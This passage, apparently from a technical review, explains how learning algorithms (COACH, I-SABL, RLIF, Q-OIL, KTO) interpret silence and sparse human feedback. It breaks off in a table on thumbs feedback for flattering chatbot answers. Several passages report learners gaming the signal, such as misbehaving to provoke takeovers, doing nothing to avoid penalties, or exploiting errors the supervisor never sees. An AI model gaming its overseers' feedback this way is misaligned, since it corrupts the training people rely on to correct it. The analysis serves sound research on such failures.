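I-SABL cannot identify the strategy from silence alone. Suppose the dog has run left ten times from the same entry point, and the trainer has said nothing each time. A punishment-focused trainer would stay silent if left were correct, and so would a reward-focused trainer if left were wrong. If the program considers the three strategies equally likely, the probability that the left edge is correct is still 25% after the ten runs.

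A little explicit feedback elsewhere can greatly change what the learner infers from silence. If the dog tries an edge from another entry point for the first time and is punished, the trainer is much more likely to be one who punishes. That raises the probability that the left edge at the first entry point is correct from 25% to 75%, even though the trainer has never given feedback on that edge. A reward instead of the punishment would have lowered it to about 4%.

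These figures leave out inactive trainers, who hardly ever respond. If the program also allows for a trainer who ignores 90% of all actions, the punishment raises the probability for the left edge to only 58%. The program would need several more signals to rule out inactivity. The problem is worse in places like LambdaMOO, where users commented on about one in twenty of Cobot's actions.

A recent method for language models faces this problem in an extreme form, because its users never send negative feedback at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use signals such as whether someone copied a chatbot's answer. From these they train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer and that developers then use to train the chatbot. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it, so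 the method estimates two probabilities for each answer: p, that the user was satisfied, and t, that a satisfied user would act on it by copying. If there is no copy, the probability that the user was satisfied is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of casual replies. They copy 90% of the factual answers they like, 10% of the casual replies they like, and nothing they dislike. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer, the chance that they liked it drops from 80% to 29%. For a casual reply it drops only to 78%, so the method hardly counts the silence against the reply.

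In Loftin and colleagues' terms, these users are reward-focused to different degrees. They never punish, so silence can count heavily against an answer or barely at all, but never in its favour. The method therefore limits the harm from silent approval but, unlike I-SABL, cannot learn from it.

It also has trouble telling satisfaction from readiness to copy. If users copy 72% of answers of some kind, they might like 80% and copy 90% of those, or like 90% and copy 80% of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their method gives an unbiased result if its estimates of who was satisfied and who was ready to act are correct. But its equations treat the two probabilities in the same way, so copying data alone can't be used to tell them apart. They report that the method produced more accurate reward models than competing methods in tests that hid some existing ratings to imitate silence. It is still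 unknown whether it works as well for people who really did stay silent.

### Reading the trainer's reactions

Another approach is to look for signs of approval the trainer gives without pressing anything. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a system that learns how people's facial reactions relate to how well a task is going. It needs no explicit feedback during or after this learning.

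*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals as feedback, recorded by electrodes on a person's head while a robot works. The robot learned poorly from occasional programmed rewards alone. With the brain-signal feedback added, for several participants it eventually did about as well as a robot with a detailed programmed reward. Even participants whose brain signals were hard to interpret gave the robot some useful guidance.

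Facial expressions and brain signals could distinguish a trainer who silently approves from one who silently disapproves or is thinking about something else. But they may fade for the same reason that praise does. Someone who has watched a robot do the right thing a hundred times may have stopped reacting to it, and the robot would then learn little more from their face and brain signals than from the absence of button presses.

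## Does it help to read feedback as a comparison with current behaviour?

People react less to a success they have come to expect. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* treats this as useful information, proposing that feedback shows the learner how an action compares with its usual behaviour. Routine success should then draw little or no praise. The paper's learning algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), relies on this idea.

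### The advantage function

The comparison has a standard mathematical form:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. V(s) is the value of following the current policy from state s onwards. It equals the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each. The *advantage*, A, is Q(s, a) minus V(s). It is positive if the action is better than the learner's usual behaviour in that state and negative if it is worse.

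Suppose a right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the learner chooses the right action with probability p, its expected value V is p, so the right action has an advantage of 1 − p and the wrong one has an advantage of −p.

| Right action chosen | Advantage of the right action | Advantage of the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.90 |
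| 99% | +0.01 | −0.99 |

By the end, a trainer whose feedback matched these numbers would give almost no feedback on correct actions, and their silence would be accurate. If they left out signals weaker than 0.3, they would start as reward-focused, become balanced and finish as punishment-focused. In the dog task, some volunteers changed from reward-focused to balanced, but hardly any changed from balanced to punishment-focused.

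A mediocre action can earn praise early in training and criticism later. If three actions are worth 0, 0.6 and 1, the middle one has an advantage over the learner's current behaviour of about +0.6 when the learner nearly always chooses the worst, and about −0.4 once it nearly always chooses the best. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* points out that behaviour analysts teach trainers to give feedback in this way, to taper praise, and to match its strength to the size of the improvement.

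The advantage function fits less well with the surplus of praise in earlier studies. Advantages average zero under the learner's own policy, so feedback that matched them would contain equal amounts of praise and criticism. At 90% accuracy, 100 actions would bring 90 × 0.1 = 9 units of praise for the correct actions and 10 × 0.9 = 9 units of criticism for the wrong ones. But the Tetris trainers studied by Knox and colleagues gave more positive than negative reward in every condition. They may have been slow to notice improvement, which would produce a surplus of praise. If a trainer thinks the learner is right half the time when it is right 80% of the time, the average feedback per action is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3.

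### How COACH changes the policy

An actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place.

In a simple version, the program stores a preference θ for every action in every state and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(s, a) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, b))

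The sum covers every action b available in the state. At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It picks an action at random according to the probabilities.
2. It looks back d steps, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and works out which change in the preferences would make the action it took then more likely.
3. It adds this change to an *eligibility trace*, a running record of such changes, after multiplying the old record by λ, a number between 0 and 1.
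4. It adds up any feedback that has just arrived and changes the preferences in proportion to the total.

With s and a taken from d steps ago, steps 3 and 4 are

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + αfe

Here e is the trace, ∇π is the direction in which the preferences must move to make the action more likely, f is the feedback and α is the step size. Dividing by π stops the learner from favouring an action just because it takes that action often and so gets more feedback on it.

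Suppose left and right are equally likely, α is 1 and the trace is empty. A reward of 1 for going left raises the left preference by 0.5 and lowers the right one by 0.5, so the probability of going left rises from 50% to 73%. A punishment of −1 would instead lower it to 27%. If the trainer says nothing, f is 0 and the probability stays at 50%, but the step remains in the trace, so later feedback can still apply to it.

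COACH therefore keeps a praised action when the trainer goes silent, whereas an algorithm that scores silence as zero can lose it. Unlike TAMER, COACH also doesn't unlearn the action when praise is weak.

### What the convergence result requires

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* argues that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This requires the average feedback for an action to equal Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) is any number that is the same for every action in that state. Subtracting v(s) doesn't change the average policy update, because the action probabilities must add up to 1 and so an amount common to all actions cancels out.

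In a one-step task, different kinds of consistent trainer meet this condition. If right actions have a value of 1 and wrong ones 0, a trainer with v = 0 rewards every success and ignores mistakes, while one with v = 1 ignores every success and punishes mistakes. A trainer with v = 0.5 rewards successes and punishes mistakes equally. COACH moves the policy in the same direction on average for all three, without needing information about which kind of trainer is giving the feedback.

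When a trainer gives advantage feedback, leaving out the praise does less harm as the learner improves. In the two-action example, the share of the average update that comes from criticism equals the learner's accuracy, so leaving out praise removes three-quarters of the update at 25% accuracy but only a tenth at 90%.

The condition fails if the trainer judges different actions by different standards. In the earlier coffee example, people had mostly stopped praising coffee but still commented on nearly every cup of tea, so COACH too would learn to serve tea, the less popular drink. A trainer can safely taper praise only if they hold the new action to the same standard as the familiar one.

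A trainer would also have to know the learner's policy to give exact advantage feedback, but they can only estimate it by watching. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) therefore describes the feedback as depending on the policies the trainer observed earlier.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, accept the convergence argument for advantage feedback but show another limit. If the trainer gives ordinary rewards instead, COACH can settle on a poor policy because the algorithm ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 at once. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1.

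Their variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to later steps. They prove that it converges with ordinary rewards, with advantage feedback, and with feedback of 1 for every action that matches the trainer's target policy and 0 for any other. The proofs assume consistent feedback, so they don't cover a trainer who gives 1 for a correct action at first and later says nothing.

The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that feedback continues forever. If the task ends at a goal ten steps away, the circling problem returns. At γ = 0.99, an agent earns about 9.6 by taking ten correct steps to the goal, but about 50 by stepping forwards and back forever.

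### Simulated trainers and a robot

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* compares COACH with two other algorithms in a small grid where the learner had to reach a goal without crossing a row of forbidden squares. A program acted as the trainer and calculated the exact advantage of each action. COACH did best. After 100 episodes, a simplified version of TAMER had never reached the goal in 29% of runs, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward, was still doing badly in 14%. When the program instead rewarded every right action, whatever the learner's current policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

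Shah and colleagues had better results with Q-learning, which did well in their 10 × 10 grid even with advantage feedback. An algorithm designed for ordinary rewards can therefore sometimes learn well from such feedback.

The robot study used the same TurtleBot as the demonstration of TAMER's unlearning. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer pressed buttons worth +1, +4 or −1.

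| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Turn away from a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

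With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including time to check that it worked. For cylinder navigation, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave it a single reward of +4 on arrival. The robot could then drive to the cylinder without the ball.

The lure worked because a reward of +4 used a trace with λ = 0.9999. At 33 milliseconds per step, an action's weight in this trace takes almost four minutes to halve, so one reward could strengthen the whole approach, including steps that had received no feedback. The ordinary buttons used λ = 0.95, which halves the weight in just under half a second. This faster decay and a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds allowed for reaction times, which typically range from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

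The study is limited evidence for COACH because its results are qualitative and the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who tapered praise on purpose. It shows that the method can work for someone who trains in line with the theory, but not that ordinary people train this way. TAMER's failure with the lure is also weak evidence about how to interpret praise, since TAMER has no way to reinforce a long series of actions.

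### The habitual mistake

The dog experiment in the same paper is evidence against the advantage function as a model of how people give feedback. A detour that a dog takes on every walk has an advantage of zero, so people following the advantage function would give it no feedback, but participants criticised it.

Trainers may instead compare an action with the best one available. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes a model in which people choosing between two examples of behaviour prefer the one with less *regret*, meaning the one closer to optimal behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses the corresponding score for a single action, the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. A trainer who used this score would stay silent after every correct action, including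 the first.

| What the trainer compares the detour with | After bad walks | After detours | After good walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's usual behaviour | Praise | Silence | Criticism |
| The best route | Criticism | Criticism | Criticism |
| Participants' average response | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |

Neither standard predicts all three responses. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people judge behaviour by what they believe the agent can do. For example, a short road along a cliff is better than a safe detour only if the car will drive well enough to stay on the road. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's ability significantly changed which behaviour they preferred.

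This could explain the dog results if participants thought that a dog described as "alright" could have done better. But the dog experiment did not measure their beliefs, so almost any pattern of feedback would fit this explanation.

The criticism that contradicts the advantage function is useful to the learner. If a learner always takes the detour and its trainer gives exact advantage feedback, it gets no signal and never improves. COACH can learn from criticism of the detour, because its convergence condition allows feedback to be measured against any standard that is the same for every action, including the best route.

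However, the basic update responds slowly to criticism of a strong habit, because it multiplies the feedback by the probability of doing something else. With two actions and α = 1, bringing the probability of the habitual action below 50% takes 6 punishments if it starts at 90%, more than 50 if it starts at 99%, and about 500 if it starts at 99.9%. The TurtleBot used a variant that changes the preferences directly, which would need only 5 punishments starting from 99%.

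### What COACH does not repair

With COACH, the learner keeps whatever policy it has when the trainer stops giving feedback, good or bad. If the learner is right 70% of the time at that point, it will keep making mistakes 30% of the time.

COACH doesn't learn from silent approval either. If a dog with a punishment-focused trainer runs to the correct edge on its first try and the trainer stays silent, COACH leaves that edge's probability at 25%, whereas SABL, if set up for this trainer, would raise it to 67%.

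The effect of a mistaken punishment also lasts. With four equally likely edges and α = 1, one accidental punishment lowers the correct edge's probability from 25% to 11%, and silent correct runs do not raise it again. Without praise, it can recover only if the trainer punishes the other edges. On average, the policy improves as long as the trainer punishes a larger share of wrong runs than of right ones. If a tired trainer punishes 5% of right runs by accident and only 5% of wrong ones, the feedback no longer favours the correct edge.

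### COACH with a deep network

Arumugam and colleagues adapted COACH to a deep neural network that chose actions in Minecraft from screen images. Two of the authors trained the agent to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. In the first task, most of their feedback was criticism near the start. By the end of the second, they had almost stopped giving feedback while the agent patrolled correctly. The researchers left tests with non-expert trainers to future work.

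The original COACH did badly on both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating one action, however much feedback it got. Deep COACH adds a term that keeps the action probabilities close to equal, so a few feedback signals can change which action is most likely. It then always takes the most likely action, so the trainer can see the effect of the feedback.

However, Deep COACH's policy no longer stays unchanged when the trainer is silent. The algorithm stores each feedback signal with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and keeps learning from random samples of these records even when no new feedback arrives. Late in the patrol task, these updates sometimes made the agent cut across the room, but it almost always corrected itself after a few more updates.

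The way it stores feedback also causes a problem when trainers approve silently. A series of steps without feedback enters the memory only when a signal follows it. If the trainer comments only on mistakes, the correct steps just before a mistake enter the memory with a punishment attached. The step before the mistake gets 35% of the punishment's weight, and the one before that gets about 12%.

### Later work with scores and comparisons

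*GUIDE* (2024), a larger study with real trainers, compared its own method with a version of Deep TAMER but did not test COACH. GUIDE's method adds people's scores directly to the task's reward. The study recruited 50 adults, each of whom gave feedback for five minutes on one game and ten minutes on each of two others.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies COACH differently, as guidance that acts on the policy update. It argues that any signal measured against the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. If a trainer gives such a signal and the program adds it to the reward, the same correct action will receive less reward as the learner improves.

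Feedback of this kind also becomes harder to interpret as the policy it referred to changes. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that a regret-based method needs to know which policy produced the behaviour. Otherwise, it may attribute a poor result to chance when the policy caused it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models, where this confusion with chance does not arise. It argues that regret is a better basis than reward for learning from people's preferences about intermediate steps of reasoning.

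Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the scores from GUIDE's 50 participants. They found that people often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, and attributed this to changing expectations. But their plots do not show when people gave each score, so ordinary inconsistency could produce the same pattern.

The method compares clips only within the same five-second window. Each window contains ten clips, which make 45 pairs, and the program learns to predict which clip in a pair scored higher. If a good clip and a bad one score 0.9 and 0.3 early in training, and similar clips score 0.1 and −0.5 later, the good clip ranks higher both times. A general decline in praise therefore does no harm. When feedback quality was high, the method did better than learning the scores directly. A version that combined the models of all the evaluators also did better than a reward designed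 by experts.

In principle, these comparisons could also handle one-sided feedback. If silence counts as 0, it ranks above a punishment and below a reward, so an action the trainer silently approved would rank above a punished one nearby, even if the trainer never gave praise. But if the trainer says nothing for the whole five seconds, all 45 pairs are ties, whether the ten clips were all correct or all wrong. Every clip in the data had a score, so Ji and Chen's experiments do not show how well the method would work with a trainer who had stopped responding.

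## What happens in systems where people mostly report errors?

A safety driver takes the wheel when the car drifts but does nothing when it keeps its lane. Someone using a chatbot may complain about a wrong answer and say nothing about ten right ones. People using systems like these usually stay silent, whatever their temperament. Their silence is good evidence of approval only if they would have reacted to a mistake.

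### What a takeover says about the steps before it

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, the recording has three parts: the robot acting alone, the last few steps before the takeover, and the supervisor's correction. HG-DAgger, a widely used method, trains the robot to imitate the corrections and discards the other two parts.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use all three parts. They assume that the supervisor has some standard of "good enough", leaves the robot alone while it meets that standard, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. Their learner estimates a cost Q(s, a) for each action and chooses the cheapest. The recording supplies three kinds of constraint:

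- For uninterrupted steps, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For the last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- During a correction, the supervisor's action must cost less than any alternative.

B is the border between acceptable and bad, set at 0. An uninterrupted step adds max(0, Q − B) to the training error. Suppose the learner assigns a cost Q of +0.3 to passing close to a wall, and the supervisor lets it pass. The error is 0.3, so training lowers Q. If Q was already −0.4, the error is zero and the step has no effect. Silence can therefore show that an action is acceptable, but never that it is better than another acceptable action. This is a weaker interpretation than in SABL, where silence from a punishment-focused trainer is evidence that the action is the one the trainer wants.

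Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner. They counted the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad because the car planned 15 steps ahead.

| Method | Supervisor's steps before collision-free driving | All steps before collision-free driving | Jerkiness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating full demonstrations | not reached in 1,680 | not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
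| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

With this car, expert intervention learning, which also learns from uninterrupted driving, took twice as many steps as HG-DAgger to learn to avoid collisions. But it drove more smoothly, with jerkiness close to the human driver's 0.0114. Corrections come from emergencies, so a car that imitates only corrections learns to swerve. In simulation, where a program played the supervisor, expert intervention learning also needed less driving than the other methods.

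### Scoring an undisturbed step as zero

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as the only reward signal. The step just before a takeover scores −1 and every other step scores 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then carries the penalty back to the actions that led to the takeover. The supervisor does not need to be good at the task, because the robot learns from when they step in and does not have to copy what they do.

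In a simulated task of turning a pen in a robotic hand, Luo and colleagues compared a supervisor who usually stepped in when the robot's action was clearly worse than their own with one who stepped in at random.

| Supervisor's own skill | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| about 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |

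When takeovers were well timed, even a supervisor who could barely do the task taught it to the robot fairly well. Neither random takeovers nor the silences between them carry information about the robot's behaviour. Yet in another task, which involved a hopping robot, the learner with random takeovers still averaged 91 out of roughly 100. Something other than timing must have helped there, perhaps the example data that Luo and colleagues gave the learner at the start.

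In another test, a person supervised a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, it could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

This reward has the same loophole that let the slipping robot switch off, because doing nothing earns 0, the best possible score. The method works only if supervisors also take over when the robot does nothing, which they seem to do.

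The mathematical analysis by Luo and colleagues uses a different reward, 1 for each undisturbed step and 0 for a takeover. They say this adds a constant to every step and doesn't change the result. That is true for the endless tasks they analyse, but not for tasks that end at a goal.

### Leaving undisturbed steps unlabelled

A third design gives undisturbed steps no score of their own. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set the value of each action the supervisor takes to +1 and the value of the action the robot was about to take to −1. An undisturbed step gets its value from what follows:

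Q(s, a) = γ max Q(s′, a′)

Peng and colleagues assume that steps where the supervisor doesn't intervene match the supervisor's preferences. But the formula can give a high value to a step the supervisor would not have liked. Suppose a car drifts towards the kerb and the driver takes over, so that at the kerb, steering back has a value of +1 and carrying on has a value of −1. The formula takes the higher of the two, so at γ = 0.99 the step that brought the car to the kerb is worth +0.99. The car learns to steer away once it reaches the kerb, but this term gives it no reason to avoid drifting there.

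Peng and colleagues found a worse version of this problem in preliminary tests. When they gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control, the agent learned to misbehave because misbehaviour made the person take over.

The final method still did well. In a driving simulator with heavy traffic, the car reached its destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 training steps, with the person driving for 37% of those steps. The success rate was 4.5% for HG-DAgger and 47% for the method from *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). The 2020 method also imitates corrections, but gives them extra weight because people tend to step in at the hardest points of a task.

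Peng and colleagues removed the undisturbed steps in a second simulator to see whether they mattered. The success rate fell from 73% to 33%. However, the learner also learns from these steps how the car moves and what each action leads to, so the drop does not prove that the supervisor's tacit approval was what helped. Peng and colleagues report no spread for the reduced version, which suggests a single run.

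Having too many steps without human intervention can also cause trouble. As the car improved, these steps far outnumbered the corrections in its memory, and it sometimes lost the ability to pull away from a standstill, although the person had shown it how several times. Peng and colleagues therefore drew half of each training batch from the periods of human control. Without this, the success rate was again 33%.

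### Supervisors judge a stretch, not a step

All three designs assume something about when people step in. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked these assumptions by recording eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The data cover 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps, and the person was in control for about 40,000 of those steps. The researchers had separately trained programs to estimate how good each action was and how close the robot was to success.

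People took over when the robot had stopped making progress or begun to lose it, even though its actions at those moments were about as good as at other times. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) likewise found that the decision to correct a robot depends on its preceding movements, and that many corrections come very late.

If people judge stretches of behaviour, the lack of an intervention at a single step is weak evidence that the step was good. A robot can make a clumsy movement during a successful attempt, and the supervisor will not intervene because the attempt is still progressing. But a supervisor who reacts to lack of progress will take over from a robot that stands still, so the robot cannot avoid RLIF's penalty for interventions by doing nothing.

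Teegavarapu and colleagues used this finding to build a simulated supervisor that intervenes when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. Tests with it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people. A simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions matched that ranking less closely. The comparison covered only six algorithms, though, and the researchers had tuned the simulated supervisor on human data.

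In these tests, four people supervised two simulated tasks, and RLIF did not learn either task within the available training time. It may have needed more time, or the participants' takeovers may have been less informative than those of the operator in the peg task.

### Late takeovers

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes a supervisor who adds up the robot's recent errors and steps in once the total passes a threshold. If the robot makes an error of 0.1 at every step and the supervisor considers the last ten steps, a threshold of 0.5 leads to a takeover after the sixth step, and a threshold of 0.8 leads to one after the ninth. With a threshold of 1.2, the supervisor never takes over, because ten steps add up to only 1.0. The robot can then drift slightly off course for the whole trip, and every step will look approved.

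The designer also has to decide how many steps to blame for a takeover. Suppose the learner counts the last 15 as bad, as the small car did:

| Bad steps before the takeover | Good steps counted as bad | Bad steps counted as good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 25 |

No fixed number of penalised steps suits a supervisor whose reaction time varies. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the last step before a takeover most and earlier steps less, because it is less certain that they contributed to the takeover. It also penalises only the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

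### Tolerant and inattentive supervisors

A tolerant supervisor lets mediocre behaviour pass, and then the learner has no reason to improve it. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than optimal the resulting policy can be. Part of the limit is

δε / (1 − γ)

where δ is how much worse than the supervisor's choice an action must be before they step in, and ε is how often the learner's choice differs from theirs. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 2, on a scale where a perfect score at every step would total 100. Doubling the supervisor's tolerance doubles it. The rest of the limit depends on how good the supervisor's own standard is.

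*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that many different policies may avoid takeovers, but only some of them do the task well. RLIF performs well when takeovers are highly informative, but worse as they become less informative. The paper proposes a method that learns from takeovers without assuming that avoiding them is enough to do the task well.

Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold of their simulated supervisor and got the best results with a moderately strict one. A very strict supervisor kept the car out of situations it needed to learn about, while a very tolerant one gave it neither corrections nor demonstrations. In a racing game, they used a supervisor program that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. The learner improved quickly at first but then stopped, because some bad situations were recorded in its data as good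 and some good ones as bad.

The most serious failure occurs when the supervisor stops watching, because the learner then treats unseen mistakes as approved. Peng and colleagues assume that the person is attentive throughout training, but attention can be hard to sustain. In their study, people found it exhausting to supervise a learner that moved randomly. The researchers removed the randomness partly for that reason and partly because a version with random movements reached its destination in only 20% of test drives.

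A learner can also estimate how a particular supervisor decides when to step in. *MILE* (2025) models this decision. Participants first watched the robot make three attempts, so that they knew what it could do. They then took over whenever they liked, and controlled the robot for 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a baseline that always predicted none. Like I-SABL's estimate of the training strategy, such a model helps a learner judge how much it can infer from a period without intervention.

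Q-OIL, the algorithm that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their findings, does not depend on what silence means. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for each step under human control. Undisturbed steps get no bonus or penalty.

The robot could learn to cause takeovers to get the bonus, as it did in the preliminary tests by Peng and colleagues. With a bonus of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bonus would add 0.495 to the estimated value of the mistake just before a takeover. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the second to value what comes next, so the bonus adds nothing to the value of the mistake.

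In tests on two-armed robots that already had some training, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with none for the best competing method. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30%. However, someone still has to tell the robot whether it has finished the task, and a supervisor's silence was supposed to replace that information.

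### When a brain-signal detector stands in for the button

Taking over a robot requires effort, but a brain-signal detector picks up the trainer's reaction to a mistake whether or not the trainer does anything. The usual signal is the *error-related potential*, a pattern in the brain's electrical activity that appears when someone makes or sees an error. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes it as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event, followed by a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

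The brain signal is much faster than a button press, but it is hard to distinguish from other brain activity. The review illustrates the pattern with an average of 185 recordings from one person, whereas a learner has only one recording for evaluating its last action.

Since the signal marks errors, the simplest design treats the absence of a signal as approval. Suppose a robot takes 100 actions, 80 of them correct. The detector catches 70% of the errors but also raises a false alarm after 30% of the correct actions.

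| | Detector reports an error | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right actions | 24 | 56 |
| 20 wrong actions | 14 | 6 |

The six missed errors become false approvals. If the program scores a reported error as −1 and everything else as +1, right actions average +0.4 and wrong ones −0.4, so the learner can still tell them apart if it tries each action often enough. But a wrong action that has been tried only once has a 30% chance of being recorded as approved.

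A designer might make the detector stricter so that it punishes fewer right actions. Suppose it now gives false alarms after 5% of right actions but catches only 40% of errors. Right actions average +0.9, but wrong actions now average +0.2. The right action still earns more in a one-step task, but in a longer task the robot could gain by making mistakes indefinitely, as the slipping robot did by wandering.

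Random misses even out over time, but errors the trainer never notices do not. If a robot spills water behind its own arm, where nobody can see it, the trainer's brain doesn't react. The detector then reports an error only as often as it does after correct actions, so spilling water also averages +0.4, and more data won't correct the mistake.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how accurate such detectors are. The researchers used a different signal, changes in blood flow at the front of the brain, measured by a headband with infrared light. They recruited 25 people to watch or control a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When participants were watching, the program played well at first and then badly for the rest of the attempt.

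The classifiers distinguished good play from bad with an average F1 score of 67%. This measure falls with both missed cases and false alarms. When the classifiers also had to separate bad play from very bad play, the average score was 46%. They did worse on people whose data they had not been trained on, but a small sample from the new person improved the score by 17% in the simpler task and 41% in the harder one.

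Blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond, so the signal reflects a stretch of play and can't identify one bad action. In the dog task, three rats would appear and leave in that time. The electrical signal is faster, but movement disturbs it more easily. Santaniello and colleagues tested the detector but did not train a learner with it. Their labels recorded how well the program was playing, which may differ from what the participant thought of it.

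### Chat assistants

Chatbot users are under less pressure to report errors than a passenger whose car is about to hit a wall. A user who gets a wrong answer can just close the chat. Users may also not know that the answer is wrong, since many asked because they didn't know it.

Complaints and corrections are fairly common in conversation. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the chatbot conversations in a standard collection. This feedback includes messages that point out an error or rephrase a request. The rate per answer must be much lower. If every conversation had five answers, and 30% of conversations had one piece of feedback each, users would have commented on 6% of answers.

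These comments are also of limited use for training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the details of users' complaints could improve a model's answers to short questions, but not to longer and more complex ones. How useful the feedback was depended largely on the quality of the user's original request. A complaint after a vague request may show only that the model guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

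Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Most methods for training on preferences need pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the better one, but a thumb rates one answer on its own. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method for labels of this kind. For each answer, the program calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. It compares r with z, a measure of how far the model has moved in general. The training error is

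- λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for an answer labelled good
- λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for an answer labelled bad

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the error changes. Training therefore makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ handle unequal numbers. With 1,000 good labels and 4,000 bad ones, a designer can set λ₊ to 4 and λ₋ to 1, so that both groups count equally in total. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could match a method based on pairs even after they removed up to 90% of the good examples.

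They had removed those examples themselves, though, whereas users who choose when to press a button leave out some kinds of answer more than others. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 plain answers and 10,000 flattering ones. Users like 90% of the plain answers and 70% of the flattering ones. They press thumbs-down for 10% of the answers they dislike of each kind. They press thumbs-up for 10% of the flattering answers they like, but for only 1% of the plain ones they like.

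| | Plain answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 90 | 700 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down after weighting | 198 | 593 |

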